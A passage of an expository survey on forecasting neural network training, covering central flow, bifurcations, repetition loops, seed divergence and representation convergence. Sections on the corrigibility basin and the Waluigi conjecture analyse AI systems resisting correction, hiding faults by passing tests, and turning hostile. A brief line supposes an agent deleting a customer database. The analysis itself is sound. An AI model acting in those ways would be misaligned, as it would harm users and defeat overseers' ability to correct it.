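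L(x, y) = ½yx² − ε(x + y)

The valley runs along the y direction, and its curvature across the floor is y. The second term tilts the floor slightly, so gradient descent increases y by about ηε per step. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y rises by 0.003 per step until it reaches the limit of 2/0.3, or about 6.67. The central flow then keeps y there. The formula gives σ² = 2ε = 0.02, so the typical swing is about 0.14 to either side.

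When the curvature reaches the limit of 2/η in several directions, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues set three conditions that only one matrix meets: no curvature rises above 2/η, the weights bounce only in directions at the limit, and the matrix is a valid covariance matrix.

The flow also gives a forecast of the loss. With one bouncing direction, the bounces add an average of ½λσ², which equals σ²/η at the limit. The smoothed training loss should therefore be

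L(w(t)) + σ²/η

Cohen and colleagues prove that L(w(t)), the loss along the flow, never rises. On this account, the bouncing causes the temporary increases in the real loss, while the network makes steady progress along the flow.

### How well it predicts training

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow by running it alongside gradient descent from the same starting weights. They used six types of network, including a vision transformer and a small sequence transformer, on CIFAR-10 images and a synthetic sorting task. The flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, much closer than the usual smooth approximation did, which leaves out the bouncing. It also matched the smoothed loss curves at several learning rates. During part of the vision transformer's run, the weights bounced erratically in three directions at once, and the flow still predicted the variance in each.

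This is strong evidence that the bouncing affects the later path mainly through its variance. Calculating the central flow requires the starting weights and the training data, and takes so much compute that it is feasible only for small networks. Each central flow also describes only one run, so a run with a different seed may need its own.

The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate increases. Very high rates sometimes make real training diverge halfway through, which never happens in the flow. Large spikes and abrupt kinks in a network's function can also reduce its accuracy. Predictions are often worse for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use, than for squared error.

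The largest gap is that the tests calculated the slope from all the training data at every step, whereas engineers normally use a small random batch. Cohen and colleagues were not sure that a single smooth path exists with random batches. They suggested that an equation might still predict the loss curve even if none can predict the weights.

### Refinements in 2026

The original derivation was informal and didn't define exactly what "average" meant. Berthier makes it more precise by treating the loss as a steep valley with a slight downward tilt of size ε along its floor. The weights bounce at every step, the swings grow and shrink over about 1/√ε steps, and the midpoint drifts along the valley over about 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these take 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow averages over a period long enough to include many cycles of growing and shrinking swings, but short enough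 that the position along the valley hardly changes. As ε approaches zero, gradient descent should approach the central flow.

Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because his method doesn't prove that the paths converge. He also has to assume that the average path stays within the stability limit, and he gives an example where it doesn't. If the tilt in the small example above has no sideways part, so that −ε(x + y) becomes −εy, x shrinks almost to zero while the curvature is still low, so there is hardly any swing to amplify when the curvature passes the limit. In Berthier's simulation, the weights stayed beyond the limit for a long time and then diverged. He suspects that the central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, such as noise or rounding error. Such a disturbance may be necessary for forecasting the average path, even though it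 ruins a forecast of the exact one.

Other researchers average over shorter periods to keep more detail. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and length. Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026) also tracks the size of the swings, and reproduces how sharpness overshoots the limit and then settles. The central flow doesn't reproduce this because it holds sharpness at exactly 2/η.

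Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, show how the methods fit together. They start from a function of two positions, w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/2η

Setting its slope with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), one step of gradient descent from w to w′. Setting its slope with respect to w′ to zero gives a step from w′ back to w. Both conditions hold only if the weights are at rest or alternate between two positions. Regis and Chewi derive both flows from this function and show that the central flow is the rod flow averaged over the cycles of growing and shrinking swings. They also extend the central flow to Adam and AdamW, algorithms commonly used to train language models.

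The assumption that sharpness stays at exactly 2/η is only approximately true. Farid trained a small transformer and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above this limit, although the curvature along the actual steps equalled it. *Edge Flow* reports a similar excess when several directions reach the edge, and its equations reproduce part of that excess. The excess probably has little effect on the loss.

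### What a forecast of averages requires

The central flow works because the training data and the learning rate stay fixed. New data would change the loss and therefore the valley. Likewise, a company that measures how often its chatbot gives wrong answers this month can expect a similar rate next month only if the model and the users' questions stay much the same. The company also needs enough conversations to average, and they must not all depend on the same hidden cause.

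The system must also stay in the same regime. In the vision transformer's run, the usual smooth approximation followed gradient descent well for about 2,900 steps. A forecaster who had checked it only on those steps would have had good reason to trust it, but it became inaccurate soon afterwards, when the sharpness reached 200. The central flow stayed accurate because the threshold was built into it. A record of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after the system crosses a new threshold.

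Even a correct average may not help someone worried about a single harmful event. A developer could accurately predict that 99.99% of an agent's actions will be harmless, but the remaining 0.01% might include deleting a customer's database. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may appear in large models when smaller ones showed no sign of them, and that developers may not discover an ability until someone happens to type the right input.

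The frequency of a rare event is itself an average, but measuring it takes far more cases than measuring the frequency of a common one. An event with a one-in-a-million chance has about a 99% chance of not appearing at all in 10,000 independent trials. If a harm is so great that it can happen only once, there are no earlier cases from which to calculate its frequency.

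## The case that attractors and critical points anticipate behaviour

A forecast of averages can fail when a system crosses a threshold. On a third view, researchers can predict the thresholds, and the states the system settles into on either side of them, without following its path.

Farid gives a small example from gradient descent. The loss

L(u) = ¼(u² − 1)²

has two valleys, with their lowest points at u = −1 and u = 1. The curvature at both points is 2, so the stability limit of 2/η implies that they become unstable once the learning rate η exceeds 1. The weight then alternates between two values, a and b, on either side of the lowest point. If one step leads from a to b and the next leads back to a, it follows that

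ab = 1/η and (a − b)² = 1 − 1/η

At η = 1.05, the two values are 0.87 and 1.09. Runs that start at 0.5 and 1.2 both end up alternating between them, so the pair is an attractor. The distance between the values grows smoothly from zero as η rises past 1, so η = 1 is a critical point.

At η = 1.236 the weight starts to cycle through four values. As η rises further, it cycles through eight, then sixteen, and so on, with ever shorter intervals between thresholds. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found in the 1970s that each interval is eventually about 4.669 times as long as the next, and that this number is the same for every smooth map with a single hump. The first two thresholds are therefore enough to estimate the rest. The next should come at about 1.236 + 0.236/4.669, or 1.287, and the series should end near 1.30. In Farid's simulation, the weight cycled through eight values near 1.29,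 and from about 1.31 he found no cycle of up to 64 values. Beyond that point the weight's path is chaotic, but the estimate of where the chaos begins is right to within about 1%.

Farid's *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports the same scaling in a language model. The experiment used a modified form of text generation that feeds back a weighted average of the possible next tokens instead of drawing one at random.

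Ordinary training follows this sequence less neatly, because a network's curvature changes as it learns and tends to stay near 2/η. Farid trained his small transformer at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, with three seeds. The loss alternated regularly at low learning rates and became gradually more irregular at higher ones, with no single point where regular behaviour became chaotic. A sharp threshold can blur when the system itself adjusts the relevant quantity instead of an engineer fixing it.

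### Proved, measured and conjectured

These are some of the parallels in Farid's survey, with the grade he gives each:

| Grade | Idea from physics | Behaviour of language models or their training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in a simplified model | Synchronisation | Attention draws the internal states of different tokens together from layer to layer |
| Proved in a simplified model | Periodic orbit | Gradient descent alternates between two positions |
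| Measured in trained networks | Basin of attraction | Step size and batch size affect which minimum training reaches |
| Measured in trained networks | Periodic orbit | A model repeats the same phrase or sentence over and over |
| Conjectured | Basin of attraction | Some prompts lead to repetition and others do not |
| Conjectured | Metastability, a long stay in a state that is not an attractor | Text remains coherent for a long time before it drifts |

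A proof about a simplified model may not apply to a trained one. Farid checked the first entry on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He measured alignment with a number that equals 1 when the internal states of all the tokens point in the same direction and is near 0 when their directions are scattered. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, this number rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model it was already 0.81 at the first layer and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The theory therefore describes the untrained network well but explains little about the trained one that people use.

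Farid's full table contains only these two conjectures, and both concern text generation, which researchers have studied in this way for only a few years. But text generation also provides the best case for the third view.

### Escape from repetition loops

At low sampling temperatures, language models often fall into loops and repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Farid compares a loop to a well that holds a particle. Heat jostles the particle, and occasionally a run of kicks carries it over the edge. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the rate of escape in 1940. When the temperature T is low compared with the height of the barrier ΔE, it is

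rate = A exp(−ΔE/T)

where A depends on the shape of the well. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) points out that small changes in the barrier or the temperature change this rate greatly.

In a repetition loop, the barrier is the gap g between the score of the repeated token and the score of its best rival. The sampling formula weights each token by exp(score/T), so the rival is exp(−g/T) times as likely as the repeated token. If only one position in the loop has a serious rival, the chance of escape in each cycle is roughly exp(−g/T), and the average wait is about exp(g/T) cycles. With g = 5, that is about 150 cycles at T = 1 and 22,000 cycles at T = 0.5. The average wait is easy to calculate, even though nobody can predict in which cycle the text will escape or what words will follow.

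The formula becomes less accurate at higher temperatures because weaker rivals add more to the chance of escape. Suppose that, besides the best rival, 1,000 other tokens each have a gap of 8. At T = 1, together they are about 50 times as likely as the best rival. At T = 0.3, they add less than 5% to the chance of escape.

Farid tested the theory on GPT-2 and on a version of Pythia with 160 million weights. He gave each model 40 short prompts and generated 320 tokens from each, always taking the token with the highest score. In both models, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. The text stays the same while a loop lasts, so the scores from this single run determine the exact chance of escape at any temperature T. The theory predicts that, at low temperatures, the logarithm of that chance falls linearly with 1/T, with a slope of −g. The gaps inferred from the slopes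 typically differed from the measured gaps by 6% or 7%. Farid also sampled new continuations and counted how many were still in the loop after one, two and four cycles. In all 24 comparisons for each model, the observed fraction was within two standard errors of the calculated chance.

The agreement on slopes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result follows almost directly from the sampling formula. Any program that draws tokens this way would produce the same result. The theory doesn't predict the gap itself, which has to be measured on the model.

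### A barrier that grows and levels off

The gap widens as the loop continues, because each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the text and makes the model more likely to repeat it again. In GPT-2 the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If the repeated token had a single rival, a model sampling at T = 0.5 would draw the rival about once in 3 cycles at the first of these gaps, once in 107 at the second and once in 1,400 at the third.

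Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If it grows steadily, a loop can become permanent at any temperature. If it grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles c, so that g = g₁ + γ ln c, the chance of escape in cycle c is roughly

exp(−g/T) = exp(−g₁/T) × c^(−γ/T)

The sum of these chances over all cycles is finite only if γ/T is greater than 1. The loop therefore has some chance of never ending when T is below γ, but is certain to end eventually when T is at or above γ. T = γ would then be a true critical temperature. If the gap levels off, however, every loop eventually ends and there is no critical temperature.

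Levelling off was the best description of 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. The gap typically approached a value of about 4. The practical question is then how long the text will be. If m equally strong rivals each have a gap of g, the chance of staying in the loop for N cycles is about exp(−Nm exp(−g/T)). Setting this to one half gives

T½ = g / ln(mN/ln 2)

The temperature needed for an even chance of escape therefore falls roughly as 1/ln N. With g = 5 and one rival, it is about 1.0 for 100 cycles and 0.52 for 10,000.

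Farid found this pattern in both models. In GPT-2, the median temperature that gave an even chance of escape fell from 0.67 over one cycle to 0.40 over 1,024. The formula fitted the decline closely, but only after he adjusted g and m to allow for the many weaker rivals. With the measured gap and a single rival, it overestimated the temperature by nearly 40%. The figures for the longest horizons are also extrapolated. A run of 320 tokens holds only about 14 cycles of typical length, and Farid assumed that the chance of escape stayed constant beyond the end of each run.

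### Larger models and attempts at control

Farid repeated the analysis on Pythia models of four sizes. As model size increased from 70 million to 1 billion weights, the typical gap after levelling off rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature that gave an even chance of escape within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. It is unknown whether these trends continue in larger models.

Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model, failed in a different way. It is a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Farid gave it 18 school mathematics problems at each of several temperatures, and it never fell into an exact loop. At T = 0.2 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts reached the length limit. The escape formula doesn't cover this kind of repetition, because no fixed sequence of tokens recurs.

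Farid also tried to use the theory to prevent repetition. He counted a text as coherent if it was not in a loop, not much more repetitive than human writing and not too surprising to a second language model. At the best fixed temperature, 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent. He then tested three automatic controllers:

- One raised the temperature whenever a loop began. At a base temperature of 0.3, it cut the share of texts that ended in loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still too repetitive.
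- Another cut the text back to the start of the loop and drew new tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts remained too repetitive.
- The last adjusted the temperature continuously according to how repetitive and surprising the text was. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, so it did not reliably improve on the fixed temperature.

Farid's explanation is that the controllers change only the randomness of the next draw, while the earlier repetitions stay in the text and keep influencing the model. Accurately forecasting when an exact loop would end was not enough to produce good writing.

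These results come from a preprint by a single author, who used an AI assistant to write and run the code. He has released the code, so others can check the calculations. The models are tiny by current standards, and he wrote the 40 prompts himself.

### The corrigibility basin

Some writers on AI safety use the same vocabulary for claims that nobody has measured. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2017 post called *Corrigibility* that corrigible AI systems, which help people correct their faults or at least don't resist, have a broad "basin of attraction". In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he says that an ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences will persist or grow. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to match its overseer's preferences,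 even if its own preferences matched them imperfectly. Engineers would therefore only have to get close enough for later versions to correct the remaining errors.

A LessWrong post from December 2025, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that this process corrects only the faults people can detect. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Unless they understand how the ocean differs from the lake, more tests on the lake won't help.

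A simple equation shows where the disagreement lies. Let d be a system's distance from full corrigibility, c the share of that distance that each round of correction removes, and ε the new error that each round adds. Then

d(n+1) = (1 − c) d(n) + ε

If c is between 0 and 1, d settles at ε/c from any starting point, for example at 0.2 if c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Christiano's argument depends on c staying well above zero. The LessWrong post implies that c is high for visible faults but near zero for faults that appear only later, perhaps after a system has spent a long time examining its own goals. Hidden faults would then accumulate. Training could even reduce c, because a system might learn to pass a test without losing the underlying fault.

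The post's author accepts that better tools for inspecting models would catch more faults, but expects the benefit to level off quickly. The author considers the approach almost certain to fail, based on an attempt to list the hidden faults a design might have, but admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. Neither side has measured c.

### The Waluigi conjecture

Cleo Nardo made another claim about attractors in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates two ideas in the post. The Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games, is that training a chatbot to have some good quality makes the opposite quality easier to bring out. The collapse conjecture is that the bad character is an attractor, so a long enough conversation will reach it.

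Nardo argues for the conjecture by treating a chatbot as a mixture of possible characters. A rude reply rules out the character that is always polite, but a polite reply doesn't rule out a rude character that is pretending to be polite. The chatbot should therefore be able to change from polite to rude, but not back. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became hostile and didn't become friendly again.

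Commenters found a mistake in the argument. Suppose that a good character always replies A, a bad one replies A or B with equal probability, and each is equally likely at the start. Every A makes the bad character less likely. The probability that the first n replies are all A is

½ + ½ × (½)ⁿ

This approaches one half, so in half of all conversations B never appears, however long they last.

The conjecture can still hold if the model considers only a limited number of recent replies. With a limit of 10, the probability of the bad character never falls below 1/1,025, so B always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of coming next and must eventually appear. With a limit of 100, that chance can fall to about 1 in 10³⁰, which is negligible. The result also depends on how often the bad character produces B. If it does so in only 1% of its replies, a limit of 100 leaves a chance of about 1 in 370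 per reply, and the change would probably happen within several hundred replies. Unless that percentage is measured, the conjecture gives no useful estimate of when a chatbot will change.

Nardo conceded in the comments that the change is not inevitable and that "attractor" might be the wrong word. A model could also end up repeating a single word forever.

### Four tests of an attractor claim

Words such as "attractor" and "basin" may be only metaphors. If a chatbot is rude for ten replies in a row, calling rudeness an attractor adds nothing to that observation. People also use the word for topics that conversations between two models drift towards, and for goals, such as gaining resources, that many kinds of agent might adopt. A claim about an attractor or basin is more than a metaphor if it passes four tests.

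The first is a definition of the state that lets two observers agree on whether the system is in it. Farid's program recorded a loop with a period of k tokens when the last 3k tokens consisted of the same sequence three times. Corrigibility has no comparable measure. A hidden bad character is also hard to define, since a chatbot may be rude only because the user's messages invite it.

The system should also return to the state after a disturbance. Farid compared GPT-2's internal state at each point in a loop with its state one period earlier. The typical difference fell from 51% of the state's size in the first cycle to about 1% in the twelfth, as it should in a system approaching an attractor. A more direct test would be to change a word mid-loop and see whether the old pattern comes back. For the Waluigi conjecture, the Bing conversations show only that the rudeness lasted. A researcher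 could test whether it returns by coaxing a rude chatbot into being polite and seeing whether it becomes rude again.

There should also be a control parameter that researchers can measure and vary. For repetition loops, it is the sampling temperature. When Farid let GPT-2 generate freely, 68% of texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. For the Waluigi conjecture, it could be the number of earlier replies that a model takes into account.

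Finally, someone should make a prediction before seeing the result. Farid's calculations correctly predicted how many new continuations would stay in a loop, but only once the loop had begun. He lists predicting the start of a loop from the prompt and weights alone as an open problem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's Waluigi post predicted that the collapse, if real, would mostly disappear once models trained on many conversations in which an assistant recovers from small lapses. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with such conversations and one without, and comparing how often each stays hostile after a rude reply.

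## Whether training runs that diverge still produce the same behaviour

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so two training runs can produce networks that have different weights but give the same answers. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict a network's behaviour without being able to predict its weights. Researchers have recently measured how easily training runs diverge and what diverged runs still have in common.

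### A disturbance to one weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran an experiment with four steps:

1. Train a network for a chosen number of steps, which can be zero.
2. Copy it and add a small disturbance to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end on the same data in the same order, with the same random flips and shifts of the images.
4. Compare the finished networks.

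They also made the computer's arithmetic exactly repeatable. Without a disturbance, the two networks finished identical, so any difference at the end came from the disturbance.

Their main comparison was the loss barrier. Let θ and θ′ be the two finished sets of weights. The barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the mixed weights move in a straight line from θ′ to θ. The barrier is how far the highest loss on that line rises above the losses at its two ends. In the earlier two-valley example, L(u) = ¼(u² − 1)², the loss is zero at the bottom of both valleys and ¼ halfway between them, so the barrier is ¼. If two networks lie in the same valley, the barrier is close to zero and engineers can merge the networks by averaging their weights.

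In the main test, ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, trained for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Changing a single weight out of about a million by roughly 0.01% of its typical size at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. Ordinary hardware introduces larger errors than this, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that a run will repeat unless the arithmetic is repeatable too.

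The sensitivity soon faded. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, had any effect. A falling learning rate can't explain the early change, because the rate was still rising during a 500-step warm-up. A wider, shallower network with a longer warm-up was more stable, but a disturbance at the start still produced a barrier.

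A barrier alone does not prove that two networks behave differently, because they may contain the same neurons in a different order. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is |x| whether the weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network with weights of 0 and 0, whose output is always zero.

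Kwok and colleagues therefore used a matching algorithm to reorder one network's neurons to resemble the other's as closely as possible, but the barrier did not fall. They can't rule out that a better algorithm would find a reordering that removes it, but they consider this unlikely because theirs does lower barriers somewhat between networks that began with entirely different weights. The disturbance probably changed what the networks computed.

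### Longer pre-training can reduce stability

Developers often take a network that has been through a long first stage of training, called pre-training, and fine-tune it on a narrower task. Such a network may have settled down by then, as had the ResNet-50 image networks that Kwok and colleagues pre-trained on 100 classes of pictures and fine-tuned on 10. When fine-tuning started from copies saved late in pre-training, a disturbance of up to 1% left no measurable barrier.

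Language models were less consistent. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. The last checkpoint produced the highest barriers on two tasks, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Despite this greater sensitivity, fine-tuning from the last checkpoint gave the best accuracy on the first task, 91% compared with 89% and 84% for the other two.

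OLMo, a model with a billion weights, showed a similar pattern on school mathematics problems. Of its checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, the later ones tended to produce higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pre-training can fit a model so closely to its original data that the model becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

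### Exponential separation at high learning rates

If training behaved like the simple chaotic systems that Lorenz studied, the gap between the two networks would at first grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for this growth in ResNet-20 and found it in neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights. Other researchers have found it in smaller networks.

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, used a network with 83 weights that sorts iris flowers into three species by four measurements. They changed each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and tracked the gap between the original and disturbed networks during training. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap grew slowly and irregularly, even though the loss curves of the disturbed runs coincided. At a learning rate of 1, it usually grew exponentially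 at first, with an average Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33 per step. With that exponent, the gap doubles about every two steps and grows 100-million-fold in about 56. The average excludes roughly a tenth of the starting points, where the gap fit an exponential curve poorly or grew too slowly.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, repeated the measurement on a network with about 50,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent was about 0.68 and the exponential phase ended after about 30 steps. The network reached 90% accuracy on new digits in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also where nearly every starting point began to show exponential separation. At much higher rates it learned nothing useful.

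Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that a short burst of chaos speeds up learning by making the search more exploratory. The experiment doesn't establish this, because raising the learning rate also makes every step longer, and longer steps could increase both sensitivity and learning speed without the sensitivity causing the speedup. The result does show that training can be sensitive to tiny disturbances and still end in a high score.

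The apparent conflict with Kwok and colleagues becomes smaller when the conditions are side by side:

| | Kwok and colleagues | Danovski and colleagues | Jiménez-González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | 83 weights | About 50,000 weights |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.1, then falls | 1, constant | 10, constant |
| Examples per step | 128 | All 120 | All 60,000 |
| Distance | Barrier, and straight-line distance between weights | Sum of the differences between weights | Sum of the differences between weights |
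| Period | Whole run of 25,000 steps | Up to the first 200 steps | About the first 30 steps |
| Exponential growth | No | Yes | Yes |

The two ways of measuring distance between weights can't account for the disagreement. For a network with n weights, the sum of the absolute differences is never less than the straight-line distance and never more than √n times as large, so if one grows exponentially for long, the other must too. The barrier is less closely related to either measure, and in BERT it had little or no correlation with the distance between the weights.

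The learning rate matters more. Nearby runs separate where the curvature of the loss exceeds the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and also where the curvature is negative, as on top of a ridge. The gap between runs grows exponentially only while the curvature and the learning rate stay roughly constant. A constant, high learning rate makes exponential growth easier, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the rate throughout the run. Learning rates are not directly comparable across networks, since a rate of 0.1 may be high for a network with a sharply curved loss.

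The period measured also matters, because exponential growth has to stop once the gap between runs is as wide as the region in which the weights move. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) reduced the weights at each step to a single number and could still detect both the exponential phase and when it levelled off. A phase of 56 steps would be only 0.2% of the ResNet-20 run and would be hard to see in a curve of the whole run.

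One result from Kwok and colleagues fits this explanation. When they fine-tuned the ResNet-50 from a late checkpoint, a disturbance of 0.001% at the start left the weights 39.4 units apart at the end, and a disturbance a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. If the gap had grown in proportion to its original size, the second figure would have been a thousand times the first. Early levelling-off is a plausible reason, but recording the gap at each of the first few hundred steps would test this better. There was also no measurable barrier between the final weights in this example, so weights can move far apart without leaving the same valley.

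### The same score with different answers

Disturbed runs agree closely in their overall scores. In Kwok and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, average accuracy on new images was between 88% and 90% in every setting and had no clear relation to the height of the barrier. *PolyPythias* (2025) also reports generally highly consistent training across nine new seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. A few runs were outliers, so a forecast from one or two seeds could occasionally be far off.

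Two networks that each classify 89% of images correctly might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might share none and disagree on 22% of the images. Kwok and colleagues found indirect evidence that the mistakes differ. They averaged the outputs of the original and disturbed networks, and the combined accuracy was higher when the two networks' internal states were less alike. Averaging can correct an error only if the outputs differ. The pattern did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on a harder set of images.

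Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared individual predictions directly. They took five seeds of each of the five Pythia sizes and gave them the same 4,662 passages. For each passage, they compared the probabilities p and q that two runs gave to every possible next token s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

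KL = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

The divergence is zero if the runs agree exactly. If there are only two possible tokens, and one run gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.5 to each, it is about 0.37.

For the first 16 steps, the runs agreed because none of them had learned anything and all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Then they moved apart sharply until about step 2,000, while they were learning to use the preceding text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones hardly did.

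The models' average loss fell throughout, even while their predictions were moving apart, so the loss curve alone would not have shown the disagreement. This can happen if one run first learns to use the context in some sentences and another run in others. Both then predict better than before but resemble each other less.

Agreement also depended on the word. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare tokens than before training began. Training looks transitive in Lorenz's sense for the overall loss, since different starts lead to the same long-run value, but it may not be for rare words. Larger models converged faster. That is encouraging for forecasts about today's much bigger systems, though the largest model in the study had only 410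 million weights.

To forecast how a new run will answer a particular question, a developer could test the question on several existing runs that differ only in their random seeds. If they all give the same answer, the new run probably will too. If their answers differ, the developer can forecast only the odds of each answer. Developers can afford this for small models, but few companies would train a frontier model five times for this purpose.

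### Unfamiliar data

Training pushes every run towards good predictions on the kind of data in the training set, but it does not push the runs to agree on other data. Suppose every cow in a set of training pictures stands on grass. One run might learn to recognise the shape of a cow and another might rely on the grass. They would score equally well on more pictures of the same kind, but give different answers for a cow on a beach.

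There is much less evidence on how often models trained from different seeds behave differently on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The rare tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues examined are a partial substitute for unfamiliar data, since the models had few examples of them to learn from, but they came from the same collection of text as the training data. The group also tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and found broadly the same phases of agreement and disagreement. That was a different task, but the sentences were still ordinary English.

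A better test would compare the answers of runs that score nearly equally on familiar data, using new data that differs in a known way, such as photos of cows on beaches. Until researchers do this for large models, equal scores on a standard test are weak evidence that two runs will behave alike in a new situation.

### Whether networks converge on the same representations

Networks from different runs might also have similar representations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each input. Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, so researchers usually compare how each network arranges a set of inputs, such as which pictures it places close together.

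Kwok and colleagues found that earlier and larger disturbances left the finished networks' representations less alike. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports more agreement in a language model trained on 10 billion tokens with three different seeds. The pattern of resemblance between layers was very similar in all three runs. But the researchers compared only layers within each model, and two models could have the same pattern even if their representations were quite different. The runs also began with layers already trained on formal logic, so they may have had more in common than runs started from scratch.

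The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a bolder claim about networks that differ in much more than their seed. It holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Part of the evidence is that larger language models arrange captions more like vision models arrange the matching pictures. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster could learn something about a future model's internal structure from present ones.

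Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in how researchers had measured the similarity between models' internal representations. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some standard measures give higher similarity scores for longer lists even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers to compare, which raises the best score by chance.

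To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the entire search many times. If τ is the score that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and negative results count as zero. For example, an original score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

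Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how the two models arrange all the inputs overall. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

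*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that one of these measures covers the whole arrangement and uses distances, while the other covers small neighbourhoods and ignores distances. Comparing them therefore can't determine whether scale or distance is responsible. The paper also compares the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs, and argues that models also share a large-scale structure that doesn't depend on exact distances.

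In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both conclusions. About 88% of the links that the models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the linking test mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, because the best match among shuffled pairs rises with model size and the correction therefore subtracts more from larger models. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction. They consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question.

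Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, reported that the neighbour overlap collapses with many more inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the fixed number of neighbours. Ten neighbours among 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, which is a much finer test. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. Models seem to agree more on broad groups of similar inputs than on fine distinctions.

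Shi and colleagues also propose that the training method and objective determine what independently trained models reliably share. They proved versions of this claim for two simplified models, but several of its predictions failed on ordinary trained networks.

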